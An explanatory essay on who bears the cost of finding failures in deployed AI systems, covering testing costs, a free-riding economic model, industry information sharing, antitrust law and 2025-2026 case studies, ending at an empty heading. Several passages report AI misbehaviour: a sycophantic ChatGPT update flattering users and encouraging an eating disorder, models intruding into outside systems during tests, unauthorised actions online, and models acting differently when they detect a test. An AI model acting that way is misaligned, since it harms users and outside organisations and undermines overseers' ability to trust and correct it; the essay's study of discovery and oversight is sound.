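# Who should bear the cost of discovering failures in deployed AI systems

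## What does it take to discover a failure, and who pays now?

A deployed AI system is a model or product that people outside the company that built it can use. A failure is any behaviour or property of such a system that causes harm or could cause it, including security holes. For example, a chatbot might give false medical information, a coding tool might delete files, or an attacker might find a phrase that switches off a safeguard.

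Finding a failure in a deployed AI system takes money, time and access, and sometimes carries legal risk. Together these make up the discovery cost, and no general rule settles who should bear it. The developer tests the model it builds, and the deployer may test the product or service it puts the model into. Outside specialists examine some systems, and users run into some of the failures everyone else missed.

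### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Kenya runs a chatbot on its website, using a model from an American developer. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, missed yesterday's tablet and asks what to do. In English, the chatbot correctly advises against doubling today's dose, but in Swahili it recommends taking two tablets, which raises the risk of serious bleeding. Nobody at either company knows about the error. Discovering and confirming it would take the same ordinary steps as in real cases.

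Discovering a failure first requires access to the system. Anyone can type one question for free, but a systematic search takes thousands of questions, which require a paid account or somebody's permission. Most outside evaluators have the same access as ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), and the developer decides who gets more. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies deploying other firms' models, as the pharmacy does, rarely have the developer information they would need to test them in their own setting. Some researchers rely on free credits from a developer, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats credits as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw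 them.

The search itself then needs a person who thinks of missed doses, writes natural Swahili and knows what a pharmacist would answer. It costs money whether or not it finds a failure, and the price depends heavily on how much of the work a machine does. For one chatbot, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) puts 108 test conversations at $0.17 when another AI model plays the customer and grades the replies. It estimates $540 for one human evaluator at $20 an hour, and $1,080 for two. In the pharmacy case, though, a grading model with poor Swahili, or with the same error about warfarin, would pass the dangerous answer. Adan and colleagues note that poorly served languages also cost more per unit of useful output, and exchange rates add to the bill where providers charge in dollars.

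One bad reply proves little, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To reproduce the failure, the searcher repeats the question, changes the wording, asks about other drugs and records how often the advice is wrong. The system may change in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues describe developers updating models during an evaluation, or swapping in weaker versions without notice when their servers are overloaded. Either change can spoil days of work, and the searcher bears the loss.

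Reporting a failure also takes work. The searcher has to work out whether the pharmacy or the developer should receive the report, write it so that a stranger can follow it, and consider whether the testing broke the terms of use. Brundage and colleagues write that researchers fear account suspensions and legal reprisals for this kind of work. Evaluators who work with a developer's consent may face limits on what they can publish. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of a risk report by the developer Anthropic, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions. Reporting is also the easiest step to skip. A nurse who spots the Swahili error may simply tell the patient the right dose and not report it.

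After that, the recipient bears the cost. Triage means sorting incoming reports into real, duplicate, trivial and false ones, which takes time from people who understand the product. Confirmation means running the question against the exact version in use and finding out whether the fault lies in the model or in the pharmacy's instructions to it. That usually requires records that only the two companies hold. If neither company does this work, patients still get the wrong advice even though the searcher has spent money finding the failure.

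### Searching, paying and bearing the loss

It is easy to confuse three roles in a case like this: searching for the failure, paying for the search, and bearing the loss if the search misses the failure or never happens. In the pharmacy case, a nurse might search unpaid while the patient bears the loss. If the developer hires a specialist firm instead, the firm searches and the developer pays, but the patient still bleeds if the firm misses the failure because it tests only in English.

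Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that AI companies stand to gain most from advanced models, so one can argue that they should carry most of the cost of evaluating them. It does not follow that the companies should perform the evaluations, since they have an interest in the result.

| Party | Searching | Paying | Loss if a failure stays hidden |
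|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's in-house team | Tests before and after release, with the fullest access | The developer | Lost customers, repairs, any damages a court awards |
| Contracted evaluators | Test by agreement, on negotiated terms | Clients, donors or governments | Reputation |
| Independent researchers | Choose their own targets, mostly with public access | Themselves, or whoever gives them a grant | Usually none beyond that of any other user |
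| Deployers | Test their own product in its setting | The deployer | Complaints, claims, lost trade |
| Users | Notice errors in ordinary use | Their own unpaid time | Injury, lost money, bad decisions |
| Public institutes | Test models, often by agreement with developers | Taxpayers | Public criticism |
| Insurers | Seldom search, but can demand tests | Potentially, out of premiums | Payouts, where the policy covers AI |

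The last row is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell policies designed to cover it. Where an exclusion applies, the deployer or the injured person bears the loss.

### Why testing before release misses failures

A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. In Kalkar and colleagues' example, the same model may draft emails for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and only the second use may call for independent verification. The developer of the pharmacy's model may never have considered Swahili text about missed warfarin doses, and could not have tested the pharmacy's instructions because they did not exist yet.

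Developers also keep changing systems after release by retraining models, adjusting the software around them and altering how much computing each answer gets. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days to test a system before release, where they used to get weeks, and that they often shared a single access point with capped use (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

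Rare failures take many random tests to find. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test conversations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs roughly 3/*p* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, that is about 300,000 tests. At the rates in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, those tests would cost under $500 with automated testing, assuming the grading model correctly identifies the failure, and $1.5 million with one human evaluator. A service with a million conversations a day would produce the same failure about ten times daily. A tester who already suspects that the failure involves Swahili and warfarin can search far more efficiently than by random sampling, so expertise and tips from users are very valuable.

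Some harms do not show in any single conversation. If a chatbot makes people slightly less likely to see a doctor, each reply may look acceptable, and only a comparison across many thousands of users would reveal the shift. The developer and the deployer hold the records needed for that comparison, so no outsider, however well funded, can make it without their help.

### What counts as a discovery

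The natural measure of an arrangement for finding failures is the safety-relevant discoveries it produces. A safety-relevant discovery is a confirmed, previously unknown failure that could cause serious harm and has been reported to someone able to act on it. The Swahili advice qualifies once the pharmacy or the developer has confirmed it. A complaint on social media that neither company reads does not qualify. A report of a fault that the developer already knows about does not qualify either, though it may still be useful.

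A count of reports is much easier to obtain than a count of discoveries, but much less informative. Forty patients who report the same advice produce forty reports but only one discovery, and five hundred complaints about a rude tone produce no discoveries. The count also depends on how people are rewarded for reporting. A researcher paid per report has reason to file the warfarin, insulin and aspirin errors separately, even if one fault causes all three. A falling count may mean that the system is safer or that fewer people are looking.

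Counting discoveries is also difficult, because severity is a matter of judgement, companies publish little about what outsiders found, and nobody knows how many failures remain. But a rough estimate of discoveries is a better guide than an exact count of reports.

### What a serious search costs in 2026

Finding failures costs least in ordinary chatbots. It costs far more in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, because each test is long. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects the figures. One public project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Running one model once through one of them, GAIA, cost up to $2,829. Those sums cover only one attempt at each task. On another benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had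 to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole project eight times would cost about $320,000.

Much of this spending goes to duplicate tests. Hugging Face adds that a developer, an academic group and an auditor may each pay to run the same tests on the same models because they seldom share detailed results. High costs affect academic groups first. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average cost of one popular coding benchmark had stayed roughly flat, but that runs on some models had reached thousands of dollars.

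These are prices for scoring systems on known tasks, which is easier than looking for a failure nobody has described. In open-ended work, people cost more than computing. In November 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. That is up to two person-years on one question at one company. Such people are expensive. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in a forum post that METR has to compete directly with AI developers for staff. Materials can be expensive too. The head of one evaluation firm told Axios that a realistic hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

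Public figures on the cost of a whole audit are poor. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report, cites a business lobby's estimate of "hundreds of thousands of dollars" per audit. The lobby had reason to stress the burden, and another group told the agency that audit costs were modest compared with development costs. Even less is public about what deployers spend. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that one firm paid human raters $7,806 a month to keep checking its AI agents, not counting engineers' time to fix the problems the raters found. That sum is minor for a large company, but a small pharmacy chain might well decide not to spend it.

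### A small field on uncertain money

Brundage and colleagues write that specialist evaluators rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the developers they assess, while governments fund the public institutes. METR runs on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks and tests AI models, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The grant was for general support, so only part of it will pay for testing. An earlier grant of $600,000 was only for computing.

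Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced models, in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. This estimate leaves out developers' own teams and conventional security auditors. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, with £66 million a year, had more than 100 technical staff. The field has grown since. The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations founded in December 2025, had twelve members by November 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of these members share people and funders, which would make the field narrower than the membership list suggests.

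Kalkar and colleagues find that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI signed four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers, but these will focus on catastrophic risks.

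Little of this money would go towards finding wrong advice about warfarin in Swahili, which is not a catastrophic risk in that sense. Kenya has a public AI safety institute with the right language skills. In a 2025 international testing exercise, its researchers wrote tasks and translated and annotated test data in Swahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan team ran the models itself.

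## Why do companies acting alone search too little?

A developer that pays to find the warfarin error keeps only part of the benefit. It may retain some customers and avoid a lawsuit, but the patients avoid the bleeding, and any other company whose model makes the same mistake can fix it without having searched. Economists call a benefit to other people a positive externality, and they expect markets to supply too little of anything that produces one. Scientific research is the usual example. In *Economics*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) reports economists' estimate that the world does only a quarter of the research it ideally should.

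### Varian's model of reliability

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian turned this reasoning into a model of computer systems, building on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Varian treats reliability as a public good because everyone who depends on a system benefits when it works, including those who did nothing to make it work.

Each party *i* chooses an amount of effort *xᵢ*, pays *cᵢ* for each unit of it, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The probability *P* that the system works rises with effort, but each further unit adds less than the one before. The party's expected payoff is *P* × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*. It keeps adding effort until another unit would cost more than the improved odds are worth to it, without counting what other people would gain.

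The result depends on how the parties' efforts combine, and Hirshleifer distinguished three cases. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of what everyone does, as when many builders strengthen one city wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as on Hirshleifer's imagined island, where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall and everyone floods if one family neglects its section. In the best-shot case, only the largest effort counts, as when a city under missile attack needs one successful interception.

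Total effort is the easiest case to work through with numbers. Let *x* be the total amount of searching by everyone, at a cost of 1 per unit, and let the chance that the system works be *P*(*x*) = 1 − e⁻ˣ. With no searching the system is sure to fail, and each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk. If the system works, the developer gains 10. A rival gains 4, because a scandal would damage trust in its products too. Users and the public gain 86 in total, but there are so many of them that each gains less than 1.

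The developer stops where 10e⁻ˣ = 1, which gives *x* = ln 10 = 2.30 and leaves a 10% chance of failure. The rival would search up to ln 4 = 1.39 if nobody else did, but the developer has already searched further, so the rival does nothing. No user has enough at stake to pay for even the first unit of search. Everyone except the developer free rides, benefiting from the search without contributing to it. Varian shows more generally that, under total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

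The gain to everyone together is 100, so more searching is worthwhile until 100e⁻ˣ = 1. That gives *x* = ln 100 = 4.61 and a 1% chance of failure. Net benefit (the expected gain to everyone minus the cost of searching) rises from 87.7 to 94.4. The developer has no reason to search that much, because doubling its search would lower its own payoff from 6.7 to 5.3. Liability is one attempt to make the developer count the missing 86.

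More users widen the gap. If the public's stake doubles to 172, the best amount of search rises to 5.23, but the developer still stops at 2.30.

Outsiders cannot easily fill the gap either. Suppose a public institute carries out one unit of search. The developer then needs only 1.30 more units to reach its stopping point of 2.30, so it cuts back and the total does not change. The institute improves reliability only if it does more than 2.30 units itself. This result holds only if the two searches are interchangeable, and often they are not. For example, a Kenyan team that tests medical advice in Swahili tests cases the developer would probably have ignored, so the developer has little reason to cut back its own search.

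The developer may also be the wrong party to search. Suppose a group of Swahili-speaking pharmacists could search at half the developer's cost. With a stake below 0.5, they would never start, so the developer would do the work at twice the cost. If somebody paid the pharmacists to search as much as was worthwhile for everyone, they would do 5.30 units, the chance of failure would fall to 0.5%, and net benefit would reach 96.9, more than the developer could achieve by searching harder itself.

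Varian finds that reliability is the same or lower when parties act in turn than when they act at the same time. In the example, if the developer could commit to not searching, it would leave the job to the rival, which would stop at 1.39. The chance of failure would rise to 25%, but the developer's payoff would improve from 6.7 to 7.5. The developer would struggle to make this commitment convincing, because the rival knows it can start testing again at any time.

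### Which case fits which AI failure?

Ordinary testing is closest to total effort, because a thousand questions about missed doses and a thousand about drug interactions add up, whoever asks them. Anderson also classes software testing as total effort, whereas a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer. Software companies therefore hire more testers and fewer but better programmers as they grow. Anderson reports that by the early 2000s Microsoft had more test engineers than software engineers.

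Some failures are better described as best shot. If only a very skilled team could notice that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, ten weaker teams looking for the same failure add nothing. In Varian's analysis, one party searches and the rest free ride, as under total effort. Hirshleifer found that in such cases it is generally efficient for only the parties with the lowest costs to search, which is a reason to concentrate money on a few good searchers.

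When several companies all have to do their part, safety depends on the weakest link. The pharmacy's chatbot is safe only if the developer has checked the model and the pharmacy has checked its own instructions to it. The same is true of deliberate misuse, since a person who wants dangerous help can go to whichever company has the poorest safeguards. The company with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort, and the others gain nothing by exceeding it. The companies may not even reach that level, because one that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to start.

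The table keeps the stakes of 10 and 4 and the public's 86. The 4 belongs to whichever second company's effort matters.

| How efforts combine | Search when each company decides alone | Chance of failure | Best search for everyone | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developer 2.30, second company 0 | 10% | 4.61 in total | 1% |
| Best shot | Developer 2.30, second company 0 | 10% | 4.61 by one company | 1% |
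| Weakest link | At most 1.39 each | 25% | 3.91 each | 2% |

The best achievable result is worse in the weakest-link case, where the less careful company determines the outcome, because both companies have to pay for every improvement. Extra money has to go to the company that is behind, since it would be wasted on the more careful one.

### What the model leaves out

A transferable failure is one found in a company's system that also exists in other companies' systems. There are probably many, because leading AI models learn from much of the same text by similar methods. If one model was trained on too little medical Swahili, others probably were too.

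Much of the evidence that weaknesses carry over between companies' models comes from how companies use each other's findings. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are six large developers, helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several ways around its models' safeguards. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, adds that members have exchanged collections of such techniques and used them to make their own models safer. These exchanges would be pointless if weaknesses rarely carried over. But the Forum gives no counts and has an interest in presenting its scheme as a success, so the share of failures that transfer remains unknown.

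Dangerous abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a company trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told the US Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that this passes on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. A dangerous ability that one developer finds and contains may therefore remain uncontained in a model whose maker never looked for it.

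When a discovery transfers to other companies' systems, it becomes more valuable to the public but can become less valuable to the company that pays for it. Suppose 3 of the developer's 10 comes from having a safer product than its rivals. If the rivals can fix the same fault as soon as the developer reports it, that advantage disappears and the developer's stake falls to 7. The developer then stops searching at 1.95, with a 14% chance of failure. The public may still be better off, because the rivals' systems improve too.

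Publishing a finding can also hurt a company's reputation. Customers see the failures a company reports, but they cannot easily see how hard it looked for them. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes thirty failures can look worse than one that barely tests and publishes two. The Forum warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The incentive it describes is real, though the Forum speaks for companies that would like lighter reporting duties.

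The same fears give companies a reason not to search. Once a developer has confirmed the warfarin error, it has to fix the error and decide whom to tell, and there is a record showing that it knew. A developer that never tested in Swahili has none of these problems until a patient is hurt. If each unit of search adds an average of 0.5 in such costs, the developer stops at 1.90 units and the chance of failure rises to 15%. Not searching is also risky, since a failure that first appears in the newspapers may cost more than one found early.

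A company can also spend money on protecting itself instead of its users. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes protection, such as a firewall, which makes a successful attack less likely across a shared network, from self-insurance, such as backups, which reduces only the buyer's own loss. For an AI developer, self-insurance might be a contract that passes injury claims on to the pharmacy. If such a contract halved the developer's stake to 5, the developer would stop searching at 1.61 and the chance of failure would double to 20%, while the patient's loss from a failure would stay the same.

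Finally, effort in Varian's model directly makes the system more reliable, whereas a search does so only if somebody repairs what it finds. Software engineers have long disagreed about how much repairs help. Anderson recounts that Eric Rescorla thought removing one bug would barely affect an attacker's chance of finding another. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter then found that the rate of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system fell over six years, which suggests that repeated repairs can make a system more secure. Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made vendors fix bugs faster, although attacks rose at first.

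It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. OpenBSD's maintainers were improving one body of code, while AI developers keep replacing their models, and a repair to one model may not carry over to the next. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, but nobody can do this for open-weight models, which people download and run themselves. When a failure in one model also occurs in other companies' models, one good team may be enough to discover it, but every affected company has to make its own repair, so users of the slowest company stay exposed longest.

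### Pressures that make developers search anyway

Developers do still search, and their stake of 10 can grow. In the example, if reputation, large customers and fear of regulation tripled it to 30, the developer would search up to 3.40 and the chance of failure would drop to 3.3%. Net benefit would rise to 93.3, achieving more than four-fifths of the possible improvement.

The best-known precedent is Microsoft, whose security problems, according to Anderson, annoyed customers so much that in 2003 Bill Gates halted development until every engineer had taken a course in secure coding. The company then invested in better testing and regular repairs, and later versions of Windows had fewer exploitable vulnerabilities, which were also shorter-lived. Microsoft had no serious competitor at the time, so customers can evidently exert pressure even when they can't switch to another supplier.

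Leading AI developers face similar pressures. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models, which *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites as an example of what rivals can do together. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. The US government still imposed export controls on Mythos and a more restricted model, Fable, for 18 days, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Seeing this gives a company a strong reason to find dangerous behaviour before officials do.

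But Microsoft's reform came late. Anderson argues that a company racing to dominate a market behaves rationally when it neglects security until its position is safe, and sums up Microsoft's approach in the 1990s as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The leading AI developers are still racing, and a month of testing costs them a month of sales as well as the testers' wages.

Under these pressures, companies also protect some victims better than others. Anderson cites Peter Gutmann's observation that much more effort went into protecting premium video on Windows than into protecting users' credit card numbers. Film studios had much more bargaining power than ordinary users. In AI, a bank that spends millions on a model can demand tests of the tasks it cares about, and governments worry about weapons and cyberattacks. The pharmacy's patients can't demand tests or count on similar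 government attention. Under-searching is therefore likely to be worst for failures that hurt scattered people with little influence, even at companies that search hard for other failures.

### Sharing the cost and the findings

Companies could address free riding by agreeing to search together. In the example, the developer and its rival would then count their joint stake of 14 and search up to ln 14 = 2.64. The chance of failure would fall from 10% to 7%, and net benefit would rise from 87.7 to 90.2, a little over a third of the possible improvement. Even if they cooperated perfectly, they would still leave out the public's stake of 86, which is why some proposals go further and rely on compulsory industry fees or pooled funds for auditors.

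The Frontier Model Forum is the main attempt so far to share discoveries between companies. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or safeguards. In May 2026 the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not list them or say how many there were, so outsiders cannot tell how many safety-relevant discoveries the agreement has spread.

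The members share some costs too. Meserole testified that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations over nearly three years. The UK AI Security Institute's annual budget is several times larger.

The agreement's coverage is also limited. SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to the Forum, according to Just Security, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers. The agreement deliberately concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on models that act autonomously. This focus makes it easier for the right specialists to talk to each other, but a member that found the warfarin error would have no obvious reason to report it there. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's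 *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Companies often say that antitrust law prevents them from doing more. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. US agencies withdrew their guidelines on working with competitors in December 2024. They began an inquiry into possible replacements in February 2026, the American Action Forum reports. Just Security describes company lawyers who will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms, and quotes Meserole as saying that Frontier Model Forum members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation.

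US senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill in July 2026 to remove the doubt. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of AI security risk. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose, and the bill would not protect price fixing or dividing up markets. The bill follows a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, whose protections are due to lapse on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

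The bill is contentious mainly because it would also let companies agree to delay or limit new AI systems, provided they notify the Justice Department first. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. One said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that harmed competition. However, the Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating releases, and the experts said little about reporting flaws. Chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit in September 2026 that likewise concerns an alleged agreement to slow development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

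The legal obstacle looks smaller for flaw reports alone. The US agencies stated in 2014 that antitrust law should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and the Forum's members have exchanged information about flaws since 2025 without any new exemption. Just Security's contributors, who helped shape the bill, accept that existing law presumably permits some sharing and that rivalry also discourages companies from sharing. Clearer rules would probably help most with urgent warnings and with small companies that cannot afford a legal review each time.

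They would do little about the warfarin error. Wrong medical advice does not appear to fit any of the bill's six categories, which cover areas such as weapons, critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. Antitrust rules also don't prevent a developer from testing its own chatbot in Swahili.

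## Who has found the serious failures so far?

Users, victims and their families found many of the best-known AI failures of 2025 and 2026, often after serious harm. Developers and government testers have found serious failures too, but a developer can usually choose whether to tell anyone. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to who finds the most failures, but a better guide to which failures each group can find.

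### Eight cases from 2025 and 2026

The cases in the table were deliberately chosen to include different kinds of finders. They are not a representative sample, so each group's share doesn't show how often that group finds failures. The finders include no security firm or bounty hunter. Three cases are borderline examples of deployed systems because the models harmed outsiders during tests, not in ordinary use.

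| Failure | Who found it | Who paid for the search | How long it took | Harm before a fix or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update to ChatGPT, April 2025 | Users, then OpenAI from their feedback | Users, in unpaid time; OpenAI | About two days after full release | Encouragement of anger and impulsive acts, on an unknown scale |
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | People in the photos, then journalists and nonprofits | Victims, in unpaid time; newsrooms; nonprofits | Days after a new editing button appeared | At least 1.8 million images of women |
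| ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine | His parents | The family and its lawyers | Lawsuit 15 months after the model's launch | A death, which OpenAI denies causing |
| ChatGPT's advice on epilepsy medication | The patient's parents | The family and its lawyers | Lawsuit in October 2026, after the death | A death; the claim is unproven |
| OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face; OpenAI says it noticed too | Both companies | Public 19 days after OpenAI's first internal alert | Intrusion into Hugging Face and other outside systems |
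| Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic, in its own records | Anthropic | About three months for the first group, seven for a later find | Intrusion into real organisations' systems |
| Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions online, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | Reported on August 4, 2026 | Unauthorised actions on the live internet |
| Missing safeguards on Anthropic's contractor platforms | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 11 months | Unknown, because the logging was off too |

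### What users find quickly

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic: it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. Some tested it deliberately. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites Bloomberg's account of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, which ChatGPT gave. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use and feedback for two days, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

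Users were well placed to find this failure because it appeared in everyday conversations, anyone could recognise it, and people remembered how the model had answered the week before. This enormous search cost OpenAI almost nothing, but its users spent time on it and bore whatever harm the bad advice did.

The images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were even easier to find because Grok posted them publicly on the social network X. According to the broadcaster DW, complaints began flooding in when an "edit image" button appeared in late December 2025. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) describes how Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, learned from her notifications that strangers were asking Grok to undress her in a New Year's Eve photo. Reporting the failure on X made the harm worse for her, because other users responded to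 her protest by asking for even more explicit pictures.

Outsiders then measured the scale. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis, of which at least 21 fully succeeded. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) did the largest analysis for the New York Times, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women.

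The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reached a higher total of about three million because its broader definition also covered men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which implies more than 23,000 overall.

The outsiders could do all this only because the images were public. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8 and tightened the rules again the following week, but Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. People could still make sexual images there privately, so journalists had no posts to count.

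Even public data can be risky to collect. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by his group, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform.

### What users miss

Users are much worse at finding statistical bias. Suppose an employer's AI screening tool passes 30% of applicants from one group and 27% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which looks ordinary. An investigator would need results for roughly 3,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Applicants don't have those results, which the employer holds.

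Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to notice during a conversation. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Habib believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Whether or not a court agrees, Habib could look for a pattern only because he had the conversations to read afterwards.

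Other failures look like good answers. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors write tapering schedules too, so the format would not warn a patient that the advice was dangerous. A patient would also have trouble recognizing that the Swahili advice about warfarin was wrong, since someone who already knew that would not have needed to ask.

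Users can reward a failure. OpenAI tried the sycophantic update on a small number of people before release, and they seemed to like it. The update had also trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably favoured agreeable answers. Other users exposed the failure after release. Flattery probably won approval at first because it is pleasant in a single reply and becomes disturbing only when people compare many replies or see an extreme one.

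### Failures that come out in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about taking his own life, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They sued OpenAI in August. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), they allege that the chatbot encouraged their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI had tested the model's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although its design encouraged long conversations.

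OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. In December 2026, KQED reported that families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The case is therefore evidence of how a suspected failure becomes public, but it does not yet prove what harm the failure caused.

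Lawsuits reveal only a narrow group of failures. Someone has to suffer serious harm, the conversations have to survive, a relative has to find them and connect them with the harm, and a lawyer has to think the case is worth bringing. If a Kenyan patient bled after doubling a warfarin dose, the family would probably not connect the bleeding with a chatbot, because bleeding is a well-known risk of warfarin and the hospital would have no reason to ask about one.

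There can be more lawsuits than failures discovered, as with user reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. The eight states coordinated their suits, shared lawyers and used large passages of identical text in their filings.

### Warnings that came before the harm

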